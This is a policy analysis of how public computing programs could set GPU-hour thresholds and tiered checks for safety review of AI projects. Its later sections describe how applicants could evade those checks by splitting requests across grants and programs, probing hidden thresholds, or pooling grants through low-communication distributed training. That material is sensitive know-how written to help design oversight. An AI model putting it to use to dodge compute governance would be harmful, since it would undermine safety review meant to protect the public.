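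New York's RAISE Act originally covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million to train. The final version drops the cost test and matches California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it in March 2026. New York also now uses revenue instead of compute to decide which developers are "large" and face extra duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

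The newest rule in the table instead requires a license for advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that earlier US export controls had not barred data centers from offering such remote access.

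"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its dense peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) covers a separate rule on exports to China, which has a ceiling of 21,000 TPP per chip. About 570 chips at that ceiling reach the threshold.

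A TPP threshold doesn't limit how long chips can run. At the usual utilization, 760 H100s would take four days to perform 10²³ FLOP and just over a year to perform 10²⁵. Isambard-AI's TPP is about seven times the rule's threshold.

None of the allocations converted earlier reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, let alone 10²⁶, so a program that used those thresholds to trigger review would review none of them. The EU's 10²³ threshold is more relevant to public grants. If our company used its million hours to train a language model and put it on the European market, the model would be well over that threshold, and the program could reasonably ask how the company planned to meet its duties.

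### Four ways to choose a number

#### A fraction of a legal threshold

A program could set its trigger at 10²³ FLOP, or 70,000 H100-hours, which is 1 percent of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. This trigger is easy to explain, and applicants can calculate in advance whether they would exceed it. An annex to the EU's guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), gives a method for estimating training compute from hardware, so a program wouldn't have to invent its own.

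But legal thresholds move for reasons that have nothing to do with grants. France and Germany have pushed to raise the 10²⁵ threshold to ease the burden on local companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶, the program's trigger would rise to 700,000 hours, even though no project had become safer. The choice of 1 percent is also arbitrary.

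EU rules already use a fraction as the threshold for people who modify someone else's model. A modifier normally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't know that figure and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

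Setting the threshold at a third of the starting model's pretraining compute may be a sensible way to assign paperwork, but it would work badly as a safety trigger for grants. A third of Beam's pretraining is about 770,000 H100-hours, while a third of the pretraining for the small model in *Deep Ignorance* is about 7,300. Applicants who started from Beam, the stronger model, could use about a hundred times as much compute before facing scrutiny.

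#### A lower threshold for sensitive fields

The revoked US order set its biological threshold a thousand times lower than its general one. If a program with a general trigger of 70,000 hours copied that ratio, it would review any biology project above 70 hours. Heim and Koessler estimate that biological tools need about 100 times less compute, which suggests a trigger of 700 hours. The program would then review our student's project if the thesis were about viruses, but not the 420-hour weekend experiment with Evo 2.

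This method fits the evidence better than a single threshold for every field. But a threshold of 70 or even 700 hours is so low that the program might as well rely on the question about pathogens described earlier, which applies to allocations of any size.

#### A percentile of past requests

The big practical advantage of reviewing the largest 5 percent of requests is that program staff know how many reviewers they need. It also doesn't require anyone to know how much computing is dangerous.

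A percentile threshold has no fixed connection to danger. If every applicant asked for twice as much next year, the threshold would double too. Percentiles also don't transfer between programs. Many Gateway applicants presumably request the full 10,000 hours, so the top 5 percent there could be an arbitrary selection from a large tie. At INCITE, even the smallest awards are about 2 million GPU-hours. A percentile is most useful as a check on a threshold chosen some other way, because it shows whether the program can handle the number of reviews that threshold would require.

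#### A limit on simultaneous GPUs

The November 2026 rule suggests a fourth option, a threshold based on how many chips a project uses at once. The revoked executive order had a similar test for whole computing clusters, set at 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A public program could set its threshold far lower, perhaps at 64 GPUs, and require a review before the scheduler starts any larger job. Unlike the other methods, this one doesn't depend on what the applicant wrote on the form.

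A patient user can still get around it by running 64 H100s for a year, which takes about 560,000 GPU-hours and yields 8 × 10²³ FLOP. A three-month limit on the grant would cut that to about 2 × 10²³, so the two limits work much better together. Even together, they would miss most fine-tuning and agent use, because eight H100s can hold Beam.

The limit would also stop some harmless work. Larger ACCESS projects have to measure how their code performs on many chips, and a ten-minute test on 1,024 GPUs uses only about 170 GPU-hours. The program would need an exception for short tests.

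### One design from start to finish

The methods above don't directly address an applicant who combines several grants. A program can build that possibility into the threshold. Let H be the amount of computing that no project should get without a safety review, and let k be the largest number of grants that someone could combine without the program noticing. The program then reviews every request at or above

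trigger = H ÷ k

Anyone who combines up to k smaller grants gets less than H. To reach H, they must either submit a request large enough for review or combine more than k grants.

Suppose the program sets H at 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under a third of Beam's pretraining. This figure is a judgment about general-purpose models, and a committee could defend one three times higher or lower. At 40 percent utilization, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. If up to ten grants could be combined, the trigger for each grant is about 70,000 hours.

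To estimate the workload, suppose the program gets 1,000 requests that follow the Pareto formula with α = 1.16, and that the smallest is the student's 1,000 GPU-hours. The average request would then be about 7,250 GPU-hours and the total about 7.3 million, close to the 8 million set aside for Britain's AI Open Access call.

| Grants that could be combined (k) | Trigger in FLOP | Trigger in H100-hours | Full reviews per 1,000 requests |
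|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁴ | 700,000 | Fewer than 1 |
| 5 | 2 × 10²³ | 140,000 | 3 |
| 10 | 10²³ | 70,000 | 7 |
| 20 | 5 × 10²² | 35,000 | 16 |
| 50 | 2 × 10²² | 14,000 | 47 |
| 100 | 10²² | 7,000 | 105 |

The number of reviews is proportional to k^α, so doubling k multiplies it by about 2.2. At ten hours per review, raising k from 10 to 100 increases the work from about 70 hours to more than 1,000. At k = 10, nothing in Britain's two smaller tiers or Europe's Fast Lane would need review. At k = 50, Rapid Access grants would need review, and at k = 100, full Gateway grants would too.

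These counts are rough, especially in the first rows, because the formula fits the largest requests poorly. Still, they show how many reviews a program could avoid by finding out who is behind each request. If better records lowered k from 50 to 10, the program could do 40 fewer reviews per 1,000 requests and keep the same H.

The conversion to hours also needs some caution, because a very efficient team using 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilization could perform 10²³ FLOP in about 28,000 H100-hours. For the limit to apply to that team, the program would need to lower the trigger from 70,000 hours to 28,000, which would raise the number of reviews from seven to about 21.

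The design also leaves out computing that applicants get outside the program. An applicant who can rent 300,000 H100-hours, for about $540,000 at the price used earlier, needs only 400,000 more from the program to reach H. With k at 10, the trigger would have to fall to 40,000 hours to account for this.

### How thresholds drift

A threshold set in GPU-hours gets weaker over time because newer chips perform more operations per hour and researchers find ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. Setting the threshold in FLOP and converting it to GPU-hours for each machine corrects for faster chips but not for more efficient algorithms.

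*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a nearly threefold fall per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combined many tests of ability and found somewhat faster progress.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on scale. For the largest models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.2-fold per year. For small models, the total gain was under 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold per year. Public grants are closer to the small end, so thresholds for them may become outdated more slowly than the headline rate suggests.

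The next table shows what would happen in two years to the design with H at 700,000 hours and a fixed trigger of 70,000. The fivefold row is a hypothetical faster case.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | H100-hours needed after two years | Hours needed on chips twice as fast | Unreviewed H100 grants that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 311,000 | 156,000 | 5 |
| 3-fold | 78,000 | 39,000 | 2 |
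| 5-fold | 28,000 | 14,000 | 1 |

If the program kept the same rule, it would lose nearly all of its protection in two years at the threefold rate. At the start, someone would have to combine more than ten unreviewed grants to reach H. After two years, two would be enough, or one if the program had also bought chips twice as fast.

Lowering the trigger restores the protection but requires more reviews. To keep k at 10 after two years of threefold annual progress, the program would have to lower the trigger to about 7,800 H100-hours, which would raise reviews from 7 to 92 per 1,000 requests. Before the end of the fourth year, the trigger would fall below 1,000 H100-hours and every student would need a review.

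No program could keep that up, and it probably shouldn't try. By then, people might be able to download a model with the abilities that worried the program, so refusing a grant would prevent much less. The program should lower the trigger as algorithms improve, and raise H once the abilities it stands for are widely available. No formula can determine when to raise H, so someone has to look at current models.

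The EU has the opposite problem. Its systemic-risk threshold is supposed to identify the most advanced models, but ordinary models cross it as companies use more compute. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within months. The EU therefore has to raise its threshold to keep tracking the frontier, whereas a threshold meant to track a fixed danger has to fall. If a computing program set its trigger at a fraction of the EU number, the trigger would rise whenever the EU raised its threshold, even though the program needs it to fall.

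The EU has also been slow to update its threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust it when technology makes that necessary, which the Commission can do without a new law. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but two months later Bertuzzi found that it still hadn't committed to a change. A computing program can move faster, since most programs rewrite their rules for each call. It could recalculate its threshold every year and whenever it installs new chips.

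### Sharp and graduated cutoffs

With a sharp cutoff, a request for 70,000 hours gets a full review and a request for 69,999 gets none. The rule is easy to understand, and staff can't favor some applicants over others. But the cutoff is less precise than it looks, because the same number of hours can yield several times more training for one team than for another. Applicants, including honest ones who want to start sooner, will also trim their requests to fit just under the cutoff.

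The EU lets developers above its threshold argue for an exemption, and the Commission can apply the rules to models below it. A computing program could allow both kinds of exception. A physics project that doesn't train AI could get a quick waiver for an allocation of any size, and staff could send a worrying 5,000-hour request to review.

Another option is to review smaller requests at random, with a probability that rises with size. If the full-review level is T hours, a request for x hours has an x/T chance of review. With T at 70,000, the student would have a 1.4 percent chance, a Gateway applicant 14 percent and a 50,000-hour applicant 71 percent.

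Under this rule, someone who needs 700,000 hours can expect ten reviews whether they submit 20 requests or 700, because smaller requests have proportionally smaller chances of review. The program no longer has to guess k. It can also set T higher. With T at about 233,000 hours, anyone assembling 700,000 would face at least a 95 percent chance of one or more reviews, and the program would do about 20 reviews per 1,000 requests. The sharp cutoff needs nearly as many reviews to protect against combinations of only 20 grants.

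A reviewer who randomly draws one small piece of a large project may not recognize it as such, because a well-written 1,000-hour request can look innocent. Students will also have a fair complaint if they wait two weeks because their request was drawn while a friend with the same request starts the next day. Letting small projects begin during the review would remove most of the delay, but some problems would be caught late.

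### Publishing the thresholds

All the legal thresholds above are public, and a grant program has good reasons to publish its own. Applicants could then plan for the longer wait, universities could warn their researchers, and outsiders could check that staff treat everyone alike.

Publishing a threshold also lets people plan to stay just below it. On the day the remote-access rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised companies with several data centers to assess whether the government might count the centers together, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. This advice is ordinary and lawful, and some of it is what the rule's drafters wanted, but it shows how quickly people start planning around a published number.

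A secret size threshold wouldn't stay secret for long. If applicants can tell when a request has gone to review, they can locate a threshold between 10,000 and 140,000 hours to within about 1,000 hours in seven tries. They could also find it by comparing notes with colleagues. In the meantime, honest applicants would face delays they couldn't predict.

Some other triggers are better kept private, such as the exact combination of shared addresses, similar proposals and unusual usage that leads staff to look for a connection between projects. These are harder to discover by trial and error, and an evader who knew them could easily avoid them. The program could disclose that it uses such signals and let an outside auditor check that they don't unfairly single out groups such as applicants from particular countries. It could publish the whole formula for random selection, because applicants who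 know the odds still can't predict which requests staff will draw.

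## What would be checked at each tier?

The tiers below use an upper threshold based on the 70,000-hour trigger worked out earlier and a lower threshold based on the size of a UK Gateway grant. Applicants in each tier also go through the checks for all lower tiers.

| Tier | H100-hours | Added checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Up to 10,000 | Confirmed affiliation, and short questions on subject, data and starting model | The student's thesis |
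| Medium | Over 10,000 but under 70,000 | Verified identity, a stated purpose and a release plan | A startup that fine-tunes an open model |
| Large | 70,000 or more | Owners and funders, a training plan, expert safety review and reports during use | The company's language model |

Any project, even one that needs only 100 hours, goes to expert safety review if the applicant's answers reveal work on the properties of pathogens.

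If 1,000 requests followed the Pareto pattern used to set the trigger, about 931 would be small, 62 medium and 7 large. Suppose staff spend 15 minutes on every request and two more hours on each medium or large one, and each large request takes another 40 hours of staff and expert time. Reviewing all 1,000 would then take about 670 hours. If 30 smaller requests also needed a ten-hour review each because of their subject, the total would be about 970 hours, less than a tenth of the time needed to review every request in full.

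### From banks to cloud companies

The ladder borrows from know-your-customer rules in banking, which require a bank to find out who its customers are and to match the depth of the check to the risk. A bank may use simplified checks for a basic account with tight limits and standard checks for most other customers. Higher-risk customers, such as senior foreign politicians, get enhanced checks. The bank may ask where their money came from, require a senior manager's approval and watch the account more closely.

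Size is only one factor in risk. A large pension fund may qualify for simplified checks, while a small shop that deals mostly in cash gets enhanced ones. The ladder's exception for small pathogen projects follows the same principle.

Egan and Heim adapted the banking rules to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted cloud companies to run full checks only on customers who approached the computing needed for a model like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. They deliberately left out smaller specialized models, including some that raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. They argued that checking everyone would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful. The company's million hours would cost about $1.8 million to rent, so a grant program would apply their checks at a much smaller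 scale than they intended. But the program would have far fewer customers than a cloud company, and its staff already read every application.

The US Commerce Department proposed a broader scheme in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US cloud companies to verify every foreign customer, however small, and to report any who trained large AI models that could aid cyberattacks. The bureau estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range was wide largely because the bureau was unsure how many companies resell cloud services.

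The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to know-your-customer requirements as costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse at scale. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supports the goal but also predicts that the measures would be ineffective.

The proposal appears to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the reports on AI training. *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (Gottheimer, 2026), a bill proposed in January 2026, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules for verifying foreign cloud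 customers. There would be little need for such a law if the 2024 proposal had taken effect. That month the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate foreigners' use of export-controlled technology over the internet, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

The rules the department did adopt in 2026 are narrower. Since January, it has considered exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case if the exporter meets conditions including customer checks and remote-access safeguards, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists other conditions, such as a description of the buyer's physical security and a promise not to pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users.

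Morrison Foerster advises data centers to reassess their customer checks under the November rule on remote access, because the rule also applies if a chip's use changes after export. These rules give suppliers a reason to ask where a customer's parent company is based. They don't require anyone to ask what a domestic customer is building, so a grant program would have to write its own safety questions.

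### Small requests

Confirming an applicant's affiliation exposes people who invent an employer or use a lookalike email address. The check takes a few minutes and can be mostly automated. It doesn't catch someone who steals a university account or a genuine researcher who fronts for an outsider. ACCESS requires a principal investigator to have a substantive role in the project and not merely act as a proxy for a foreign researcher. An email address can't show whether an applicant is following that rule, but a call to a student applicant's advisor might.

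The questions about subject, data and starting model take perhaps five minutes to answer, but they work only if applicants are honest.

### Medium requests

Staff verify identity by comparing a government document with the person or with an official register. This can expose impostors and people who use a false name because their own is on a restriction list. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that identifying a customer, verifying the details and recording the result would take 20 minutes on average. At that rate, verifying the company's twenty engineers would take less than seven hours.

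Stolen documents and willing stand-ins can defeat identity verification. When the bureau first asked for comments in 2021, some warned that malicious users were savvy enough to evade such checks. A collection of passport scans would also attract thieves. The 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to keep a description of each document for two years. A grant program could do the same and delete the scans.

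Staff might need an hour to read a project's stated purpose and release plan. They can then compare these with the computing hours requested, and can more easily penalize the project if it does something else. Egan and Heim note that some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to see a customer's data, so they suggest looking at how many chip-hours the customer wants and how the chips are connected. For example, a startup that says it will only run a small, already trained model has little need for 512 closely linked GPUs.

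### Large requests

An applicant for a large allocation would name everyone who controls the organization or owns at least 25 percent of it, the same test as in the 2024 proposal. This might reveal that a new AI startup belongs to a company on a restriction list. Egan and Heim expect this information to be easy to obtain because organizations already keep it for their banks. But shell companies can hide the real owners, and five partners with 20 percent each would fall below the ownership threshold.

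Universities don't have owners in this sense, so the program should ask who pays for the work and whether any funder will get the model first. ACCESS already makes Maximize applicants report all the funding behind a project, but reviewers use this information to judge whether the team has enough support to finish.

Britain already investigates some of the companies that use its public computers. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes a government scheme that gives startups time on these computers after due diligence. The scheme selects startups for strategic relevance, growth plans, technical quality and need for computing. None of these criteria concerns whether the work could be dangerous, although the scheme's focus areas include "dual-use systems", which can have both civilian and military uses.

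The training plan covers the model's size and data, the number of runs, the tests planned before release and who will be able to download the model. Reviewers can check the plan against the hours requested. Suppose the company plans to train a model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier, that takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 420,000 H100-hours. Trials, failures and later refinement might account for the other 580,000 hours, but a reviewer should ask the company whether they do.

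Merit reviewers already require much of this plan, so the safety parts might take the applicant an extra day or two. The plan is no longer a reliable guide if the company changes its mind after the award.

### A scientific panel is not a safety panel

Scientific experts often review large requests already, but a program should score safety separately from merit rather than add a question about danger to the experts' forms. Merit reviewers look for projects that are likely to succeed, and some projects would be dangerous if they succeeded. For example, a model that accurately predicts how a virus could escape immunity might deserve top marks for its method and still be too dangerous to release.

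A safety panel needs people who understand biosecurity, computer security and how to test AI models for dangerous abilities. The program could ask them to assess what the finished model would let someone do that public models don't, who would have access to it, and which test results should stop the project. Reviewers should be able to attach conditions, such as keeping the trained model private, and to say when a proposal is outside their expertise.

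The program would also have to limit who sees the reviews. ACCESS makes reviewers' comments available to the project's leaders, other panel members, its own staff, the computing centers and the National Science Foundation. That works well for comments about inefficient code, but a good safety review might explain exactly how to misuse a model.

One program would give the panel only occasional work, with 7 large requests and 30 flagged smaller ones per 1,000, so several programs could share a panel. Conflicts of interest could also be a problem in such a small field. ACCESS bars reviewers from judging the requests of recent collaborators, and a safety panel with the same rule would sometimes have to exclude its best-informed member from a review.

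### Restricted access to AI models

AI companies have some experience giving different users different levels of access. In June 2026, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to a "small group of trusted partners" that the Trump administration had approved, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI expected a wider release within weeks and objected to making government approval the long-term default.

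That month, a government directive barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly establish each user's nationality. Two weeks later, Fable was still unavailable, and many cybersecurity experts had criticized the government's action. The clearest early result was that legitimate users lost access. A grant program should avoid any criterion that its staff can't check by the time they have to enforce it.

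OpenAI also decides on safeguards by testing what a model can do. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first model to receive that rating. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance at each step. It also requires OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards.

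OpenAI could test Astra before deciding how to release it, but a grant program has to award computing hours before the applicant's model exists. The program can partly solve this problem by releasing the hours in stages.

### Staged release and reports during use

One possible model is the progress report that ACCESS requires before it releases the second half of a project's credits. The project leader describes the work so far, how the project used the machines and what remains, in up to three pages. This rule doesn't apply to Maximize projects, although the panel can recommend a shorter award while it waits for clarifications.

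A safety program would most need to release hours in stages for its largest projects, and half the allocation would be too much to release at the start. The company's first 500,000 hours would provide about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. If it first received 60,000 hours instead, it could run its trials while staying below the 70,000-hour trigger, and reviewers could then use the measured results to judge the full plan. They could require another report before releasing the final third of the hours, when the company would have an early version of the model to test for dangerous abilities.

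Pausing a project needn't waste much work, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. But a team that expects a refusal can take that copy and continue elsewhere. Staff may also be reluctant to stop a project that has already used half a million hours.

Progress reports can be false, so staff should compare them with the machine's job records. *Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that cloud companies can probably tell large-scale training from inference and estimate how much computing it used. But they can't check which data a customer used, or whether a particular safety test took place, without seeing the customer's code or data. A public program could require some access to both in return for a large grant. This would be easiest for a program like ACCESS, which already refuses confidential work.

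The paper suggests that spot checks may be enough for less risky activities, with continuous monitoring for riskier ones. If something looks wrong, the provider could slow or limit the work during an investigation instead of closing the account. UKRI already reserves the right to pause projects on the British machines, though to make room for higher-priority work.

### Delay, exclusion and false assurance

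Applicants in the medium tier would notice delays most. Small applicants would answer a few extra questions, and the largest often wait months for merit review anyway. But a startup that needs 30,000 hours this week would notice every extra day. The program could give it a first batch of hours while staff verify identities, and set a deadline for any expert review. A June 2026 executive order allows up to 30 days for the government's voluntary vetting of advanced models, according to O'Brien. Two weeks would suit a grant better, and ACCESS already expects its reviewers to answer appeals in that time.

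Affiliation checks exclude capable people, such as the retired and self-employed researchers whom ACCESS turns away. A program could instead let them verify their identity and name someone who knows their work. This would take only about 20 minutes per person, and staff would learn more from it than from a university email address. ACCESS might need the National Science Foundation's agreement to do this. Ownership checks could similarly discourage startups with foreign investors. Programs should therefore ask who controls the company and check those names against restriction lists, but not refuse anyone for nationality alone.

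The checks could also make people feel safer than they are. Staff might pay less attention to a project once it has passed review, and a company might advertise its allocation as proof that its model is safe. The program should forbid such claims and record exactly what reviewers examined.

Program staff could also test the panel, with the reviewers' agreement, by mixing ten invented proposals with hidden dangers into the year's requests and counting how many the panel caught. If the panel caught six, the program would have a first estimate of how often it detects such dangers, though with only ten cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. Real applicants who want to hide something would probably be harder to catch.

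## How could one large need be split into small requests?

A request for 70,000 hours or more would go to the safety panel, but the panel might never see a project split into fifteen requests for 50,000 hours each. The earlier threshold calculation allowed for some splitting by assuming that nobody could combine more than ten grants without the program noticing. Whether ten is realistic depends on what programs allow and whether separate grants can produce one model.

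### What applicants can divide

| What applicants divide | Example | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Several members of one team each lead a project | The program, from its own records |
| Funding grants | One investigator requests a project for each research grant | The program, if it records the supporting grants |
| Organizations | A company, its subsidiary and a university partner apply separately | The program, if it asks about owners and partners |
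| Programs | One team applies to a British program and a European one | Neither program on its own |
| Providers | A team adds rented cloud computing to a public grant | No program, unless the applicant discloses it |

If an applicant splits a project among several principal investigators, each of them has to answer for a project and could report the scheme, and identity verification makes it harder to invent investigators. Every extra organization has to exist legally in some form. Splitting a project between programs or providers needs no accomplices, however, and honest researchers do it routinely. Applicants can also spread a need over several years through renewals, so a program has to decide over what period to add up their allocations.

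### What published rules allow

ACCESS has the most detailed rules. An investigator can generally have one project for each merit-reviewed research grant, and must put all research without such a grant into a single request. Researchers who collaborate closely should apply together, with one as principal investigator. Over its lifetime, a funding grant can bring in credits only up to the Accelerate limit, which is about 22,500 H100-hours on DeltaAI. Investigators can't move credits between projects.

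These rules make each extra piece slow to obtain, because winning a research grant usually takes months. They would restrain a large laboratory less if it already holds ten grants, and the rule on collaborators works only if staff know who works with whom. The ban on transfers keeps budgets separate, but one project can still build on another's results, which is normal in science.

According to ACCESS, investigators can make several requests for the three smaller project types but usually only one for Maximize. The limit on requests is strictest in the tier where a full panel already reads every proposal.

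Britain is more permissive. The UK government set no limit on applications from one organization in the 2026 AI Open Access call, and UKRI set none for the earlier tier of 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours. A strict limit would be unfair to universities, since one with hundreds of research groups could submit no more applications than a startup with six employees. UKRI (2024) also told applicants for time on general research supercomputers that winning an award wouldn't restrict their applications to similar calls the next year.

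Small and medium-sized companies could apply through the 2026 call or the Sovereign AI scheme, but not both. To enforce that rule, staff have to compare applicants across the two routes. They could use the same comparison to add up each company's hours.

Europe's Fast Lane limits each allocation to a single machine. EuroHPC JU's description of the tier doesn't mention repeat or parallel applications. A team that needs two kinds of chip would have to make more than one request even if it had nothing to hide.

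INCITE, by contrast, discourages "umbrella proposals", which bundle several proposals on one scientific problem without clearly explaining how the investigators' work fits together. A loosely connected team would therefore do better to apply separately. But INCITE lets a single proposal request time at both Argonne and Oak Ridge, so its reviewers can see the whole project. Other programs could do the same to remove one honest reason for splitting a request.

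### How many grants a large run would need

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 702,000 H100-hours at the standard rate. Fourteen grants of 50,000 hours would fall just short, so the run would need fifteen. The table shows how many grants of each size are needed to reach two totals.

| Grant | H100-hours each | Grants for 10²³ FLOP | Grants for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's request | 1,000 | 71 | 703 |
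| UK Gateway | 10,000 | 8 | 71 |
| ACCESS Accelerate, upper limit | 22,500 | 4 | 32 |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane, upper limit | 50,000 | 2 | 15 |

Splitting a large need into student-sized requests is a poor strategy because 703 related requests would be hard to miss on ACCESS, where just over 2,000 projects run jobs in a typical month. Fifteen medium-sized requests could easily go unnoticed, so a program with limited staff should look for those first.

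Three Accelerate grants provide 67,500 hours, or 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, just under 10²³. One investigator would normally need three research grants to hold them all. ACCESS would release only 33,750 hours at the start and receive three progress reports before releasing the rest. Even if a program added the three grants together, the total would be below its 70,000-hour trigger. A fourth grant would raise the total to 90,000 hours and send the whole group to review.

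### Combining grants one after another

These counts assume that several small grants are as useful together as one large one. This is nearly true for grants used in sequence, because a later job can continue from the latest saved copy of the model, even under a different project or on a different machine. Besides the parameters, the job needs a record of how far training had progressed through the data and the running averages used to calculate the next parameter updates.

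The files are large but portable. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) puts one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model at about 130 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer that in under 20 minutes, though the running averages would add to the total.

The main drawback of using grants one after another is the delay. A 50,000-hour grant lasts about a month on 64 GPUs, so fifteen in a row would take 16 months. If the compute needed for a given level of performance fell threefold per year, someone starting at the end of that period could train an equally good model with less than a quarter of the compute. A program that limits how many GPUs a user can run at once would therefore make this kind of splitting much less attractive, even if it never identified the people doing it.

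### Combining grants at the same time

Running all fifteen grants at once would take only a month, but ordinary training doesn't work well across distant machines. The chips share their adjustments after every step, and in a data center a step can take less than a second. A single exchange for a model with billions of parameters can take tens of minutes over a home internet connection, as *Agora* explains (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026).

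DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, reduces the number of exchanges. Each site starts with the same model and trains its own copy on different data for perhaps 100 steps. It then sends a central server only the difference between its copy and the starting model. The server combines the differences:

new model = old model + η × (p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + …)

Δ₁ is the first site's change to the parameters, p₁ is its share of the tokens processed, and η controls the size of the update. Suppose two sites processed the same number of tokens, and one raised a parameter by 0.10 while the other raised it by 0.06. The average change is 0.08, so with η at 0.7 the server raises the parameter by 0.056. The server also carries over part of the previous update, which improves the result. Every site then starts again from the new model.

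In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) used this method to pool separate allocations on three public supercomputers: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in Tennessee. A coordinator gave each machine its own blocks of training text and took them back if the machine dropped out. Over nearly 24 hours, sites dropped out four times, and the coordinator reclaimed 1.2 percent of the blocks. No blocks were lost, and no site repeated another's work.

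The resulting model was worse than one trained on a single machine. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training on Snellius. A version with only two sites reached 37.5 and took almost 20 hours, while Snellius alone took less than six. Both methods used the same number of steps and the same amount of data per step, so a setup tuned for several sites might do better.

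Exchanging and saving the model took about 110 seconds per round. That was 32 percent of total time when the sites exchanged every 100 steps, but only 3 percent when they exchanged every 2,000. But with longer gaps, the copies drift further apart. The model was also tiny, with 0.6 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training it took about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1 percent of what the student's request would provide.

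#### Larger demonstrations

Other groups have gone much further with computers contributed over the internet. The table includes INTELLECT-1, from 2024, for comparison. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe both INTELLECT-1 and their own model in *Covenant-72B*. Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B. The last column again uses the rule of thumb.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Computers | Reported efficiency | Training FLOP |
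|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 servers with eight H100s each | 82% of the time spent computing | 6.0 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 groups with at least eight B200s each | 94.5% of the time spent computing | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 63% as efficient as centralized H100s | 2.6 × 10²² |

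Training Covenant-72B took slightly less than 5 × 10²³ FLOP. An average of 17 groups contributed to each round, slightly more than the fifteen grants in the example. The model scored 67 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. That is about the same as Meta's older Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens in an ordinary data center. Consilience, an earlier distributed model with 40 billion parameters, scored 24 percent, no better than guessing.

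Google has obtained similar results with better connections. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that the company trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, the new method averaged 64.1 percent accuracy on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for ordinary training. The sites don't have to keep pace with one another. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), in each round the central server waits for only a minimum number of sites and leaves out the slower ones.

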